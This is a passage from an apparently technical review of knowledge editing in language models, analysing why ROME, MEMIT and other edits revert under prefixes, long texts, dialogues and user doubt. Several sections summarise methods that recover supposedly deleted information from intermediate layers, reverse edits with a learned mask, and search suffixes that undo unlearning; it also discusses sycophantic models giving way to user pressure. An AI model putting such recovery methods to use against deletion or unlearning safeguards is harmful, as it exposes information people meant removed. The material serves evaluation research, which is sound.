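The comparison between AlphaEdit and ROME is more informative than either rate alone. If the selection kept every prompt on which ROME reverted, ROME reverted on 50 prompts in total. AlphaEdit reverted on 66 prompts in the set and may also have reverted on some that the selection discarded. AlphaEdit therefore probably reverts more often than ROME after Wikipedia summaries, even among all the prompts considered for the set.

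### Swapping vectors between two runs

To find where the prefix takes effect, Xie and colleagues ran the edited model on the same prompt with and without a prefix. They then repeated the run without the prefix, replacing one token's vector at one layer with the vector for the same token and layer from the prefixed run. If this makes the original answer more likely, the vector from the prefixed run carries some of the prefix's effect.

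Replacing the vector at the last subject token lowered the probability of the new answer, mainly in the earlier layers. Replacing the vector at the final position had its main effect in the later layers, where it made the original answer more probable than the new one.

The late effect is partly unavoidable. After the last layer, the model computes its answer from the vector at the final position alone, so replacing that vector with the one from the prefixed run must reproduce that run's answer, whatever caused it. The depth at which the swap begins to work is more informative, because the original answer must have reached the final position by then.

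Xie and colleagues used the logit lens to follow both answers through the layers at the last subject token. The new answer built up more weakly with a prefix, for example in layers 5 to 15, but the original answer still ranked below it throughout the earlier layers. The prefix seems to weaken the edit at "Cook" without restoring "Apple" there, as would happen if the prefix shifted the key.

The original fact may still be present at this position even though "Apple" ranks low there. Geva and colleagues found that in unedited GPT-2, the right answer ranked only about 1,000th in the subject's vector when attention extracted it. The logit lens is also least reliable in early layers, where much of this comparison is made.

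### The attention heads that bring it back

The original answer reaches the final position through attention. Xie and colleagues found that some late attention layers made it much more probable under the logit lens, while the MLPs made it less probable. When they zeroed the output of the most important attention layers in the prefixed run and repeated the swap, the original answer no longer overtook the new one.

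An attention layer has many heads that work in parallel, and it sums their outputs. The researchers applied the logit lens to each head's output and selected the heads that gave the original answer a probability above 0.1. They then set those heads' outputs to zero and measured the model's final probabilities after a prefix.

| Model and editor | Original answer, before → after | New answer, before → after |
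|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion), ROME | 57.17% → 35.58% | 16.49% → 20.71% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion), MEMIT | 56.90% → 37.36% | 15.68% → 18.38% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion), ROME | 57.83% → 36.52% | 11.84% → 17.57% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion), MEMIT | 57.54% → 32.40% | 12.21% → 26.08% |
| Qwen2.5 (14 billion), ROME | 55.71% → 39.99% | 13.99% → 21.40% |
| Qwen2.5 (14 billion), MEMIT | 55.03% → 37.25% | 13.79% → 22.24% |

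These heads evidently contribute to the reversion, but removing them doesn't restore the edit. The original answer is still more probable than the new one on average in all six rows. For ROME on Llama 3, removing the heads lowers the original answer's probability by 21.59 percentage points but raises the new answer's by only 4.22, so most of the lost probability goes to other words.

One reason may be that the prefix has already weakened the new answer at "Cook", and silencing heads in later layers can't strengthen it there. Heads below the threshold may also carry the original answer, and later layers can partly compensate for a missing component. A more informative experiment would silence the heads and also restore the subject's vector from the plain run. It would need a control that silences the same number of other late heads, because Xie and colleagues chose these heads for favouring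 the original answer, so some drop was to be expected.

They also took the heads apart mathematically. A head's output matrix W turns its input x into a sum of fixed directions:

Wx = Σ λᵢuᵢ, where λᵢ = σᵢvᵢᵀx

The directions uᵢ are the left singular vectors of W, σᵢ are its singular values, and vᵢ are its right singular vectors. The input determines only the coefficients λᵢ, which set how much of each direction the head writes. For each head, the researchers removed one direction at a time and selected the 5% or 10% whose removal most reduced the original answer's probability under the logit lens.

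In head 20 of layer 27 of the ROME-edited Llama 3, the top 5% of directions were enough to put the original answer among the five most likely words in 64.39% of cases, compared with 4.55% for the new answer. The selection rule favoured the original answer from the start, so this gap is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Removing the top 10% of directions from the selected heads during a prefixed run lowered the original answer from 61.41% to 48.64% and raised the new one from 16.12% to 22.65%. This raised the new answer slightly more than silencing the heads entirely did, so the heads may also carry information that supports the edit.

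The experiments support a weaker claim than Xie and colleagues' conclusion that these singular vectors encode the original knowledge. A direction that decodes to "Apple" shows that the head can write "Apple", but whether it does depends on the input. The head could use the same direction to answer a question about who makes the iPhone, or to repeat a word from the prompt.

### How much the heads copy the prefix

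Because all three prefixes normally contain "Apple", a head could write that word without using any memory of Tim Cook. Unedited models are also prone to this kind of error. In *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) put "Do not think of Guam" before a prompt about the Eiffel Tower's location, and did the same for every CounterFact record, using its own false answer. The false answer then outscored the true one far more often, and repeating the sentence up to five times strengthened the effect. In another example, GPT-2 placed the tower in Chicago after a prompt saying it was not in Chicago, and Llama 2 did the same after eight repetitions.

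Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, looked for the heads behind such errors. Their prompts state a falsehood and then begin the same sentence again, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". In the unedited Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), one head, head 20 of layer 27, contributed heavily to the answer stated in the prompt. Head 15 of layer 28 and head 14 of layer 31 contributed most to the remembered answer.

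So a head that Xie and colleagues link to the return of original knowledge is in the same position as one that promotes copied answers in an unedited model. The two heads that contributed most to remembered answers are not on Xie and colleagues' list for Llama 3. This suggests that copying accounts for part of the reversion, but it isn't conclusive, since Llama 3 and 3.1 are different releases and a head can have more than one function.

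Repeating "Microsoft" in the prefix instead of "Apple" would separate copying from memory. If the edited model then answered "Microsoft" about as often as it answers "Apple" after seeing "Apple" repeated, copying from the prefix would explain the result without any surviving fact. If the rate were much higher for "Apple", the model's memory of the original fact must also contribute. Xie and colleagues don't report this test, and they don't block the heads from attending to "Apple" in the prefix.

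Copying alone can't explain every reversion, because edits also fail after hop-word sentences that don't name the original answer. Jiang and colleagues found that related words, such as "France" when the false answer was "French", could also mislead unedited models. They describe recall as associative, with words in the prompt serving as cues for a stored fact. On this view, "Apple" in a prefix can be both a word to copy and a cue that helps the model recall the original answer about Cook's employer.

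An experiment on unlearning gives some further support for the memory explanation. Xie and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) to forget information about 50 targets, then searched automatically for suffixes that made it answer again. They obtained 50 working samples from 26 targets. Late heads were again active, and removing the top 10% of singular vectors from the selected heads lowered the probability of the forgotten answer from 53.95% to 28.97%. Copying is a less obvious explanation here because a suffix found this way needn't contain the answer, but the researchers don't say whether they checked that none did.

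### Reading the original answer from intermediate layers

Some tests look for the original answer inside the network without using a prefix to bring it out. *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* used ROME and MEMIT mainly to make a model stop giving an answer, then applied the logit lens to the model's intermediate vectors. One attack collected the most probable words at several layers, and another collected the words whose probability rose or fell most sharply from one layer to the next. A "deleted" answer often became likely in the middle of the network and disappeared before the end, so both attacks frequently recovered it within a short list of guesses.

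Most of these edits were meant to remove an answer without replacing it, which is a different task from changing Apple to Amazon. One version did insert false answers. After ROME edits of this kind to GPT-J, the first attack succeeded within 20 guesses for 99.2% of CounterFact facts but only 20.7% of zsRE facts. Neither figure is a good estimate for fact edits in general, because the difference between the datasets is large and unexplained. A list of 20 likely words may also contain the right city or language by chance, and testing a control model that had never learned the facts would show how often this happens.

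The same researchers tried to remove these traces by also editing what the logit lens shows at intermediate layers. Their best defence reduced the attack's success rate on CounterFact facts to about 2%, but sampling responses to rephrased questions still recovered about 28% of the answers. A model can therefore still produce an answer that a test no longer finds in the layers it inspects.

*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) restores a model's original outputs by altering the edited weights, without access to the unedited weights or to any part of the edit. It uses a bottom-rank approximation, which rebuilds a matrix without its largest singular components. This probably works because an edit such as ROME's adds one strong component to the matrix, so removing the strongest components removes much of the edit.

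*One Mask to Rule Them All* goes further and reverses many different edits with the same alteration. The alteration is a mask, a grid of zeros and ones that removes some weights from the edited matrix and keeps the others. The researchers trained it on 3,000 ROME edits to bring back the original answers while removing few weights and otherwise keeping the model close to its unedited state. On 1,700 edits not used in training, the mask for GPT-2 XL made the original answer more likely than the new one in 82% of cases while removing 10% of the matrix's weights. The success rates were 79% for Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and 68% for Qwen2.5 (7 billion).

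The mask can't simply have memorised those facts, because its training data included almost none of the subjects. The training data did include the same ten relations, but the mask also reversed 77% of edits with ten new relations in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama 3.2. Different ROME edits evidently depend on some of the same weights.

The researchers conclude more broadly that ROME and MEMIT suppress the original knowledge rather than overwrite it. In their account, the edited layer writes an exaggerated signal, later attention concentrates on it, and the original answer doesn't reach the output. The mask removed this excess attention and left the contributions of later MLPs largely unchanged.

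However, reversing an edit is weak evidence for that conclusion. Subtracting ROME's change Δ from the edited matrix always restores the original matrix W, and with it the original model. A mask that cancels most of Δ's effect should also restore the original answer, whether one calls the fact suppressed or overwritten. But with the mask, somebody can restore the answer without knowing W, Δ or the fact.

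In another experiment, the researchers kept the mask in place while ROME computed its edits, and success fell from 98% to 38%. They take this to mean that the masked weights are necessary for editing. But more than a third of the edits still succeeded, and the paper doesn't compare the result with a random mask of the same size.

### Which components an edit changes

*The Anatomy of an Edit* compares the model before and after an edit, component by component. The contribution of an attention layer or MLP to an answer y is the change in y's log-probability when its output c joins the residual stream h:

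C(y) = log p(y | h + c) − log p(y | h)

The researchers used the logit lens to calculate contributions to the original and edited answers, then subtracted the unedited model's contributions from the edited model's. They studied ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and IKE in GPT-2 XL and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, with around 50 successful and 50 failed edits per method.

In successful edits, attention in the middle and later layers promoted the new answer most. MLPs contributed little in GPT-2 XL and somewhat more in Llama 2. In the middle layers, both attention and MLPs suppressed the original answer. Failed edits showed a different pattern. The paper uses this analysis to choose where to steer a model's activations.

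This agrees with *One Mask to Rule Them All* that late attention carries the edited answer. Xie and colleagues found late heads that write the original answer, but their prompts contained a prefix and these prompts did not. Late attention probably carries whichever answer the subject and the surrounding text support more strongly.

The evidence that components suppress the original answer is less clear, because probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose "Apple" has 50%, "Amazon" 10% and all other words 40%, and a component makes "Amazon" ten times as strong without acting on "Apple". The probability of "Apple" falls to about 26%, and the formula gives the component a contribution of −0.64 to "Apple". Some of the measured suppression may therefore be a side effect of promoting the new answer. Comparing the scores the model assigns before it converts them into probabilities would avoid this problem.

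*The Anatomy of an Edit* only observes these contributions and doesn't remove components from the edited models to see which edits fail. IKE changes no weights, so it leaves everything the model stored about Tim Cook intact, yet it showed trends similar to those of ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning. The same pattern of promotion and suppression can therefore appear while the original fact is still in the weights, so finding it after a ROME edit doesn't show that the fact has been erased.

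## Long texts and multi-turn conversations

In the tests so far, the model has to state the edited fact only once, but a biography of Tim Cook might name his employer ten times. If the model chose "Amazon" with 95% probability at each mention, independently of the others, it would get all ten right only about 60% of the time. In practice the mentions depend on one another, because the model predicts each word from the text before it. Writing "Amazon" once makes "Amazon" more likely later, and a slip to "Apple" makes it less likely.

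A context can become long because the user puts a long text before the question, the model writes a long text, or the conversation continues over many turns. In all these cases, a weight edit should have one advantage over a fact stated in the prompt. The edited layer adds the new value each time the name "Tim Cook" appears, however long ago the subject last came up, whereas a fact in the prompt gets further away as the text grows. Distance alone should therefore do little harm to a weight edit, and the content of the intervening text should matter more.

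### A long text before the question

The 2024 experiments by Ma and colleagues partly support this. The Wikipedia profiles they placed before the question were roughly 300 words long, and the dialogues had three to five turns. The table shows how often Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) gave the new answer on CounterFact's edit prompts.

| Text before the edit prompt | ROME | MEMIT | SERAC |
|---|---|---|---|
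| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Subject's profile | 55.7% | 81.2% | 70.9% |
| Unrelated profile, then subject's profile | 51.7% | 79.9% | 42.2% |
| Dialogue about the subject | 56.7% | 81.6% | 69.8% |
| Same dialogue with an unrelated conversation inserted | 58.1% | 80.5% | 48.8% |

Nearly all of the drop in ROME's and MEMIT's scores comes from text about the subject. Unrelated text changes their scores by at most 4 points here, though MEMIT lost 6.8 points on zsRE when the unrelated profile came first. SERAC loses more than 20 points in both comparisons, probably because its classifier has to recognise the question in a more mixed input.

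None of these inputs is long by current standards. Yan and colleagues used unrelated text of the same order of magnitude, 512 tokens, while Llama 3.1 accepts 128,000. *DocMEdit* (2025) uses whole documents as both input and output, and requires the model to combine several edited facts with its existing knowledge to produce an updated document. In its experiments, document length and the number of facts both affected how well editors worked.

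### A long text from the model

Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, asked edited models to write articles. For an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, one prompt asks for an article about the tower that covers details such as its city, country and architect. Another asks for an article about the Champ de Mars, the park next to it. The model writes each article without seeing the other. The researchers used Wikidata to find a related subject with many links to both the edited subject (the tower) and the original answer (Paris), so the second article is likely to touch on the edited fact even though the prompt doesn't ask about it directly.

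They rated the articles from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether the subject's article treats the new fact as true, whether the related article avoids contradicting it, and whether the subject's other facts are still right. People rated a small set. For the main comparison, the researchers trained a smaller language model on those ratings and on ratings by GPT-4. These are its average ratings for 100 CounterFact edits to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, next to the success rates that the researchers measured with ordinary short prompts:

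| Editor | Short edit prompt | New fact, subject's article | New fact, related article | Subject's other facts | Articles agree with each other | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 1.2 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 6.6 | 6.9 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 31% | 5.9 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| IKE | 22% | 2.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 6.6 | 7.0 |
| MEND | 49% | 1.6 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 6.6 | 7.0 |
| ROME | 97% | 5.6 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 5.0 | 6.1 |
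| MEMIT | 98% | 5.5 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 5.2 | 6.2 |

ROME and MEMIT get the new fact into most articles about the subject, but it carries over much less well to related articles. They also badly damage the subject's other facts. Some of those facts should change, since an edit that puts a tower in Rome should also change its country. But people who wrote articles assuming the new fact was true kept more of the other facts than the ROME-edited model did.

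The spread of the ratings suggests that an average of 5.6 comes from a mix of articles that adopt the edit and articles that ignore it, rather than from articles that half accept it. Over 300 edits from CounterFact and zsRE, ROME averaged 5.4 with a standard deviation of 2.6. On a scale from 1 to 7, that average and standard deviation can occur together only if nearly all the ratings are at the two ends, so roughly three quarters of the articles adopted the new fact and about a quarter ignored it.

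Reversion can explain only some of these failures. Llama 2 had learned the original fact in only 18% of the CounterFact cases, so in most cases it had no original answer to revert to. Rosati and colleagues found that edits replacing a learned fact did slightly worse than edits adding a new one.

In the table, fine-tuning has the highest rating for the new fact in both articles but a success rate of only 31% on the short prompt. One likely reason is that an article gives an overfitted model many chances to produce the new answer. For example, an article by a fine-tuned model describes the British politician Tony Benn as a "Bostonian" who was born in Boston to parents called Boston and Boston. The naturalness rating of 3.6 reflects this kind of writing. IKE's 22% is probably an artefact of how the researchers ran the short test, because IKE scored 79% on paraphrases in the same test.

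### Whether short tests predict long ones

Across the edits, scores on short prompts barely predicted the articles' ratings. The rating for the new fact had a correlation of 0.10 with success on the edit prompt, 0.13 with success on paraphrases, and 0.17 with the short tests of unrelated facts and of consequences. The ratings for the subject's other facts and for contradictions were almost uncorrelated with every short-prompt score (between −0.08 and 0.05).

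These correlations are weak partly because scores on the short prompt vary so little. 97% of ROME's edits pass it, so passing can't distinguish the articles that succeed from those that don't. Noise in the ratings also pushes correlations towards zero. Rosati and colleagues measured agreement between human raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It was 0.55 for whether the article reflected the edit, but −0.02 for whether an article contradicted itself and 0.01 for whether the two articles contradicted each other. The human ratings covered only 12 CounterFact edits, and the researchers had already replaced some raters because agreement in the first round was so poor.

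So the low correlation for the new fact itself is informative, but the near-zero correlations for contradiction mean little. The column on whether the articles agree with each other calls for the same caution.

Rosati and colleagues read the 20 lowest-rated texts for each editor and model, where contradictions were easy to find. One MEMIT-edited model credited Nintendo with the iPod Touch and in the next sentence described the iPod as an Apple product. Another, edited to make the French writer Paul Guimard Russian-born, invented a Russian cosplayer of that name born in 1985, while the related article still placed Guimard among French writers. A third put Milan in Japan and gradually came to call it Tokyo. The edit held in that last case, but the subject shifted to a city that better fits the surrounding facts, so a test that only checks for the word "Japan" would count the text as a success.

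Later work has used these tests without settling how current editors and models compare on them. Fang and colleagues report that AlphaEdit does very well on the long-form benchmark, but they ran it on GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, which are older than Llama 2. *ScEdit* (2025) prompts edited models to write procedures, then has another model rate whether each procedure fits the new fact and whether it contradicts itself. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) tests editing on biographies, where the model must keep to the edited facts throughout a longer text.

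"Long-form editing" can also mean that the edit itself is a long text, as in *AnyEdit++* (2026). Its scores measure how closely the model's output matches a reference answer. A model can score well by reproducing the stored text, so a high score doesn't show that it would use a fact from that text consistently in an article of its own.

### A user who approaches the fact from the side

In a conversation, the user's questions can bring up related facts one at a time, and the model's own answers become part of the context. Ma and colleagues tested this with 50 false facts, each of which MEMIT had successfully edited into the Llama 2 chat model separately. GPT-4 played the user for at most five turns.

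Its instructions give the example of an edit that turns Michael Jordan from a basketball player into a baseball player. GPT-4 should first ask what Jordan is famous for, to confirm that the edit worked. It should then ask questions to which Jordan is the answer, such as "Have you heard of the king of basketball?", and finally ask again whether he played basketball or baseball. Human annotators then read the dialogues and labelled the problems.

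| What happened in the dialogue | Share | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Model gave the new answer, then went back to the original | 38% | 19 |
| Model denied the new answer and settled on neither | 22% | 11 |
| Model made obviously false claims | 78% | 39 |
| Neither confusion about the fact nor false claims | 8% | 4 |

One of the edits made Richard Dawkins the author of *Misery*, a novel by Stephen King. In a conversation that approached the fact through Dawkins's profession, the model correctly recalled that he is a biologist, but then returned to the original answer about who wrote the book, contradicting what it had said earlier. A plausible explanation is that MEMIT attached the change to the key for "Misery", so a question about Dawkins drew on knowledge that the edit had not changed. The conversation then contained both his profession and his authorship of a horror novel, which fit together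 badly. When Ma and colleagues tried the same example without the edit, the model kept to the right author even when the user expressed doubt.

In one false claim, a model listed China among the countries bordering the United Kingdom. In 16% of dialogues, a model claimed that a real person or thing was fictional. For example, one described the actress Ellie Kemper as a character played by Elizabeth Banks. Ma and colleagues suggest that a confused model invents content to support its confusion or to avoid answering.

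That may be right, but the experiment can't show how much of the invention comes from editing. The paper reports no overall rate for the unedited model in similar dialogues, and a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 makes plenty of false claims without any edit. The 38% is easier to interpret, because a model that first gives the new answer and then the original has clearly reverted. With 50 dialogues, though, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 52%. The paper also doesn't report how well the annotators agreed.

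The dialogues were also more leading than ordinary chat. GPT-4 was instructed to induce a conflict, and the closing question in the example dialogue names the original answer as one of two options. This may explain why reversion was much more common here than after the scripted dialogues, where MEMIT returned to the original answer on only 9.7% of edit prompts. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different facts. Both kinds of dialogue were short, though, so length is unlikely to explain the difference.

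True edits can fail as well as false ones. Ma and colleagues also show a dialogue in which an edit had replaced an outdated fact with the current one, but the model gave the old fact after several turns.

### Turns about something else

A test of the effect of distance should use intervening turns that have nothing to do with the edit. *Towards Effective Model Editing for LLM Personalization* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to this, although it edits user preferences instead of facts about the world. One edit ties "restaurants" to "peanut-free" for a user with a peanut allergy. The researchers inserted turns from real, unrelated chats, then made a request to which the preference was relevant, such as one for Thai restaurants. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the answer showed any awareness of the preference.

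The edited models kept acknowledging the preferences at a high rate over 10 turns. When the preference was only in the prompt, at the start of the conversation, the rate fell below 20% by the eighth turn. This would be expected if distance weakens the effect of a fact in the prompt but not of one in the weights.

The result may not carry over fully to an edit such as Cook's move to Amazon. With a preference, the model usually has no strong original answer to revert to, and unrelated chat is unlikely to prompt one. The judge was also told to accept any sign of awareness, so a model that mentioned peanuts in every answer about food would score well. Huang and colleagues found that ROME, applied in the standard way, failed to generalise to reworded and indirect questions about a preference, so persistence over many turns doesn't imply that the edit is robust in other respects.

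Edits hold up less well in conversations where the user contradicts them. In *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* (2026), edited opinions weakened further with each challenge, and pressure from the user explains that decline better than the number of turns does.

None of these experiments separates the turns about the edited fact by thousands of tokens, and none tests an edited model as an agent that reads files and web pages over a long task. This gap matters in practice because Liu and colleagues present their editor for several facts about one subject as a foundation for the memory of such agents. An agent would keep reading documents that name Apple as Cook's employer and would add its own notes to the context.

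Existing dialogues could be used to test edited facts in long conversations. *DiaLong* (2026) provides long dialogues in four sessions, each with nearly 200 questions about true and false facts. The speakers mention these facts, so a model can find the answers in the text. A test of editing would need to leave the edited fact out of the dialogue and ask about it after each session. It would also need to ask the unedited model, at the same points, about facts it already knew, because a model may lose track of any fact in a long enough conversation.

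## Contradicting evidence, doubt and persuasion in the prompt

An agent that keeps reading about Tim Cook will eventually find an article that names Apple as his employer, and a user may insist on the same thing. How the model should respond depends on the input. A document may give a different answer, a user may express doubt without giving a reason ("Are you sure?"), or a user may argue, for example by citing a recent company filing.

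A reliable document that is newer than the edit should usually change the model's answer, because Cook may have gone back to Apple, but an older document shouldn't. An edit typically gives the model an answer without a date or a source, so the model can judge how trustworthy the document looks but has little to compare it with. Often the best it can do is point out the conflict. The question "Are you sure?" is a reason to check the answer, but it contains no information about Cook, so a model that switches to "Apple" in response is only giving way to pressure. The model should give an argument only as much weight as the evidence in it supports.

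Editing tests mostly ignore these distinctions and treat any loss of the new answer as a failure. This is a reasonable way to measure whether an edit persists, but it poorly measures how well a model judges when to change its answer, especially since many test edits are false. For example, a model edited to say that Cook works elsewhere returns to the correct answer if it gives way to a user who insists that he works for Apple.

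An editing method that kept the edited answer "Amazon" in place when a user expressed doubt might also keep it in place when the prompt contained good evidence against it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) examines sycophancy, the tendency to go along with whatever the user seems to believe, in unedited models. When a claim from an apparently reliable source contradicted the user's belief, the models followed the source more often than the user. The paper treats sycophancy as closely related to the ordinary use of information in the prompt, and warns that reducing it may make models less responsive to context in general.

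### A document that gives another answer

Suppose "Apple" and "Amazon" are single tokens. The model's preference between them is then

log P(Apple) − log P(Amazon) = (w_Apple − w_Amazon)ᵀh

where h is the vector at the final position just before the output, and the two w's are the output vectors of the names. Apart from a rescaling, h is the residual stream, so support from memory and support from the document add up. In unedited Llama 3.1, as we saw, Dotsinski and colleagues found one attention head that strongly promotes the answer stated in the prompt and two others that promote the remembered answer.

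An edited fact competes with a document in the same way. Suppose the heads that draw on the edited vector at "Cook" contribute 4 towards "Amazon", and the heads that copy from an article contribute 3 towards "Apple". "Amazon" is then about 2.7 times as likely as "Apple". If the article also shifts the key, so that the edit contributes only 2.4, "Apple" becomes about 1.8 times as likely as "Amazon". A document can override an edit by supporting the other answer, by weakening the edit, or both.

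No published study seems to place a passage stating the original fact before the question and vary the passage's reliability and date. The closest results come from Park and colleagues' CHED sentences and from prefixes that repeat the original answer, but most of those texts mention Apple without stating that Cook works there.

Such an experiment would need unedited facts for comparison, because documents can easily change a model's answers about those too. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, gave unedited models a question and then a single sentence from a keyword search. When that sentence didn't contain the right answer, the worst-affected of the four models changed 70% of the answers it had previously got right. Much of an edit's apparent fragility could therefore be ordinary sensitivity to retrieved text.

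### How editing changes the use of evidence about other facts

Editing can also change how a model treats documents about unedited facts. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand made 1,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) and tested the model on 174 facts about other subjects, all of which it had answered correctly and confidently before the edits.

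For each fact, Anand wrote four passages. One agreed with the model's remembered answer. The other three asserted the same alternative answer, but framed it as a genuine update, as a plain claim that was false, or as a false claim with unsupported authority behind it. A careful model should accept the update and resist the two false claims. Anand measured the model's preference as

A = log P(the passage's answer) − log P(the other answer)

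and kept the question, the passage and both candidate answers the same before and after editing.

The average of A was misleading because A rose for some facts and fell for others. The clearer change was that the spread of A shrank, so the edited model treated different facts more alike. To test whether this did any harm, Anand ranked the model's decisions using the size of A as a measure of confidence, then calculated the error rate among the top-ranked decisions at every cut-off. The average of these error rates is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC).

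Suppose a model makes four decisions, gets two wrong, and we rank them from most to least confident. If the wrong ones rank last, the error rates for the top one, two, three and four decisions are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/2, and their average, the AURC, is 0.21. If the wrong ones rank first and last, the AURC is 0.58. Overall accuracy is 50% in both cases, but a system that acts only on confident decisions would do much worse in the second.

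The table shows Anand's results after 1,000 edits. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains small additional matrices. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%, and perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. "Matched noise" is a random change to the same layers, equal in size to the edits.

| Change to the model | MMLU | Perplexity | Spread of A, relative to before | Increase in AURC |
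|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.75% | 9.80 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Matched noise | 62.50% | 9.90 | 0.98 | 0.005 |
| Strongest noise | 37.25% | 25.97 | – | 0.088 |
| LoRA, gentle setting | 62.75% | 28.96 | 0.64 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 60.50% | 11.49 | 0.62 | 0.102 |
| AlphaEdit | 27.50% | 30.70 | 0.53 | 0.164 |

Anand stresses the gentle LoRA result because the model's MMLU score didn't change, but the result is weaker evidence than it seems that the harm comes from editing itself. All of the MMLU scores are multiples of a quarter of a point, which suggests a test of 400 questions with a standard error of about 2.4 points. Perplexity also tripled, and noise that raised perplexity nearly as much did about 80% as much harm. MEMIT provides better evidence, because its edits barely raised perplexity yet did more harm than the strongest noise.

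AlphaEdit had broken the model by this point, so its last column is a poor measure of the use of evidence. The failure depended on how Anand applied the edits. Applying the same edits in two other orders gave MMLU scores of 24.5% and 51.75%, and applying them in larger batches gave 57.5%. Edit success stayed at 100% in all these runs.

Another control paired each edited fact with the new answer meant for a different fact. At 100 edits, this reproduced all of the loss of spread that Anand had found with a more aggressive LoRA setting. Anand therefore treats that setting's result as a by-product of fine-tuning and leaves it out of the main claim.

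Anand also fitted a joint statistical model to the changes in A. Adding up its coefficients gives the average shift towards the passage's answer, compared with no editing:

| Framing of the passage | LoRA, gentle setting | MEMIT | Matched noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine update | −8.8 | +1.8 | +0.4 |
| Plain false claim | −5.7 | +3.1 | +0.6 |
| False claim with unsupported authority | −3.6 | +3.6 | +0.4 |

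LoRA made the model more resistant to all three passages, especially genuine updates, which it should accept. MEMIT made the model more willing to believe all three, and the increase was largest for unsupported authority, which it should resist. These average shifts show that editing moved the model toward trusting unsupported authority over genuine updates, but they don't show that it ended up trusting unsupported authority more.

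The problem also appeared when the model wrote its own answers. Anand built a search index with a correct, an outdated and a deliberately misleading document for each question, and gave every version of the model all three. Accuracy fell from 59.2% before editing to 47.1% after the gentle LoRA edits and 45.4% after MEMIT. Always supplying all three documents makes this a harsher test than ordinary search.

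The size of the effect on other models is uncertain. On Mistral (7 billion parameters), gentle LoRA raised the AURC by between 0.047 and 0.149, depending only on the order of the edits. These results all come from making 1,000 edits to one model, so we can't infer from them what a single edit to Tim Cook's employer would do.

### Two prompts that raise doubt

Ma and colleagues used two prompts to cast doubt on an edited fact. Both begin with the new answer, such as "Tim Cook works for Amazon." In the first, the user objects that this can't be right, says it is "pretty clear" that the answer is something else, and tells the model to rethink and give the correct answer. In the second, the user is "pretty sure" that Tim Cook works for Apple and asks "Am I right?" This prompt also includes a reply that agrees with the user and apologises for any confusion, followed by another request for the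 answer.

Both prompts are quite different from "Are you sure?". The first rules out "Amazon", so a model that accepts the user's claim has to give a different answer. The second adds an admission of error to the text before the model generates anything.

These are the shares of outputs that contained the new and the original answer, for Llama 2 chat models of two sizes:

| Editor | CounterFact, 7 billion: new / original | CounterFact, 13 billion: new / original | zsRE, 7 billion: new / original |
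|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 16.9% / 40.7% | 44.8% / 42.9% | 40.1% / 37.8% |
| MEMIT | 24.2% / 33.9% | 58.7% / 39.1% | 47.3% / 35.2% |
| SERAC | 9.0% / 40.8% | – | 20.0% / 46.3% |
| IKE | 1.3% / 49.3% | – | 7.4% / 47.4% |

When the prompt expressed no doubt, all four editors scored above 99% on CounterFact's edit prompts with the smaller model. When the prompt expressed doubt, fine-tuning did no better than the other methods, and FT-M kept the new answer in only 7.1% of cases. Even when Ma and colleagues updated GPT-J with facts that had really changed, ROME kept the new answer in 46.3% of cases and IKE in 2.1%. IKE did so badly because its edit exists only as text in the prompt, and the user's later text contradicts it.

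The larger model kept the new answer far more often than the smaller one, but both gave the original answer about equally often. This is possible because one output can count towards both scores.

The scores for the original answer probably come mostly from the second prompt. Ma and colleagues report one combined figure for both prompts. If they weighted the prompts equally, IKE's 49.3% is about what we would see if the model almost always gave the original answer when the user supplied it and almost never did otherwise.

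Results for KN, an early method that changes individual neurons, support this reading. KN produced the new answer on only 2.3% of edit prompts, so its models were close to unedited. They gave the original answer to 32.8% of paraphrases, about the rate of the unedited model on edit prompts, but to 49.1% of the doubt prompts. That is higher than the rate for ROME or MEMIT, so ROME's 40.7% is weak evidence that doubt brings back a suppressed memory. Much of that 40.7% may be agreement with an answer the user has just stated.

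*SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) scored the two prompts separately on 150 CounterFact edits. The table shows how often the edited model still gave the new answer.

| Model and method | User only denies the answer | User supplies the original answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 33.33% | 14.00% |
| GPT-2 XL, new fact in the prompt | 4.00% | 3.33% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion), ROME | 1.33% | 23.33% |
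| Llama 2 (7 billion), new fact in the prompt | 0.00% | 4.00% |

On Llama 2, ROME's edits did worse when the user offered no alternative. So a user can make the model stop answering "Amazon" without mentioning Apple, although mentioning it may determine what the model says instead. Scialanga and colleagues note that the first prompt is repetitive and often makes models repeat their input, which probably accounts for some of these failures. They don't report how often the original answer appeared, so we can't tell whether the models were recalling the original fact or agreeing with the user.

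Their own method, SAKE, kept the new answer in 92.00% and 98.67% of cases on Llama 2. It replaces the vector just before the output whenever a prompt is close enough to the edited fact. This works well when a prompt expresses doubt without giving a reason, but it could just as easily override a good reason to change the answer, which they didn't test.

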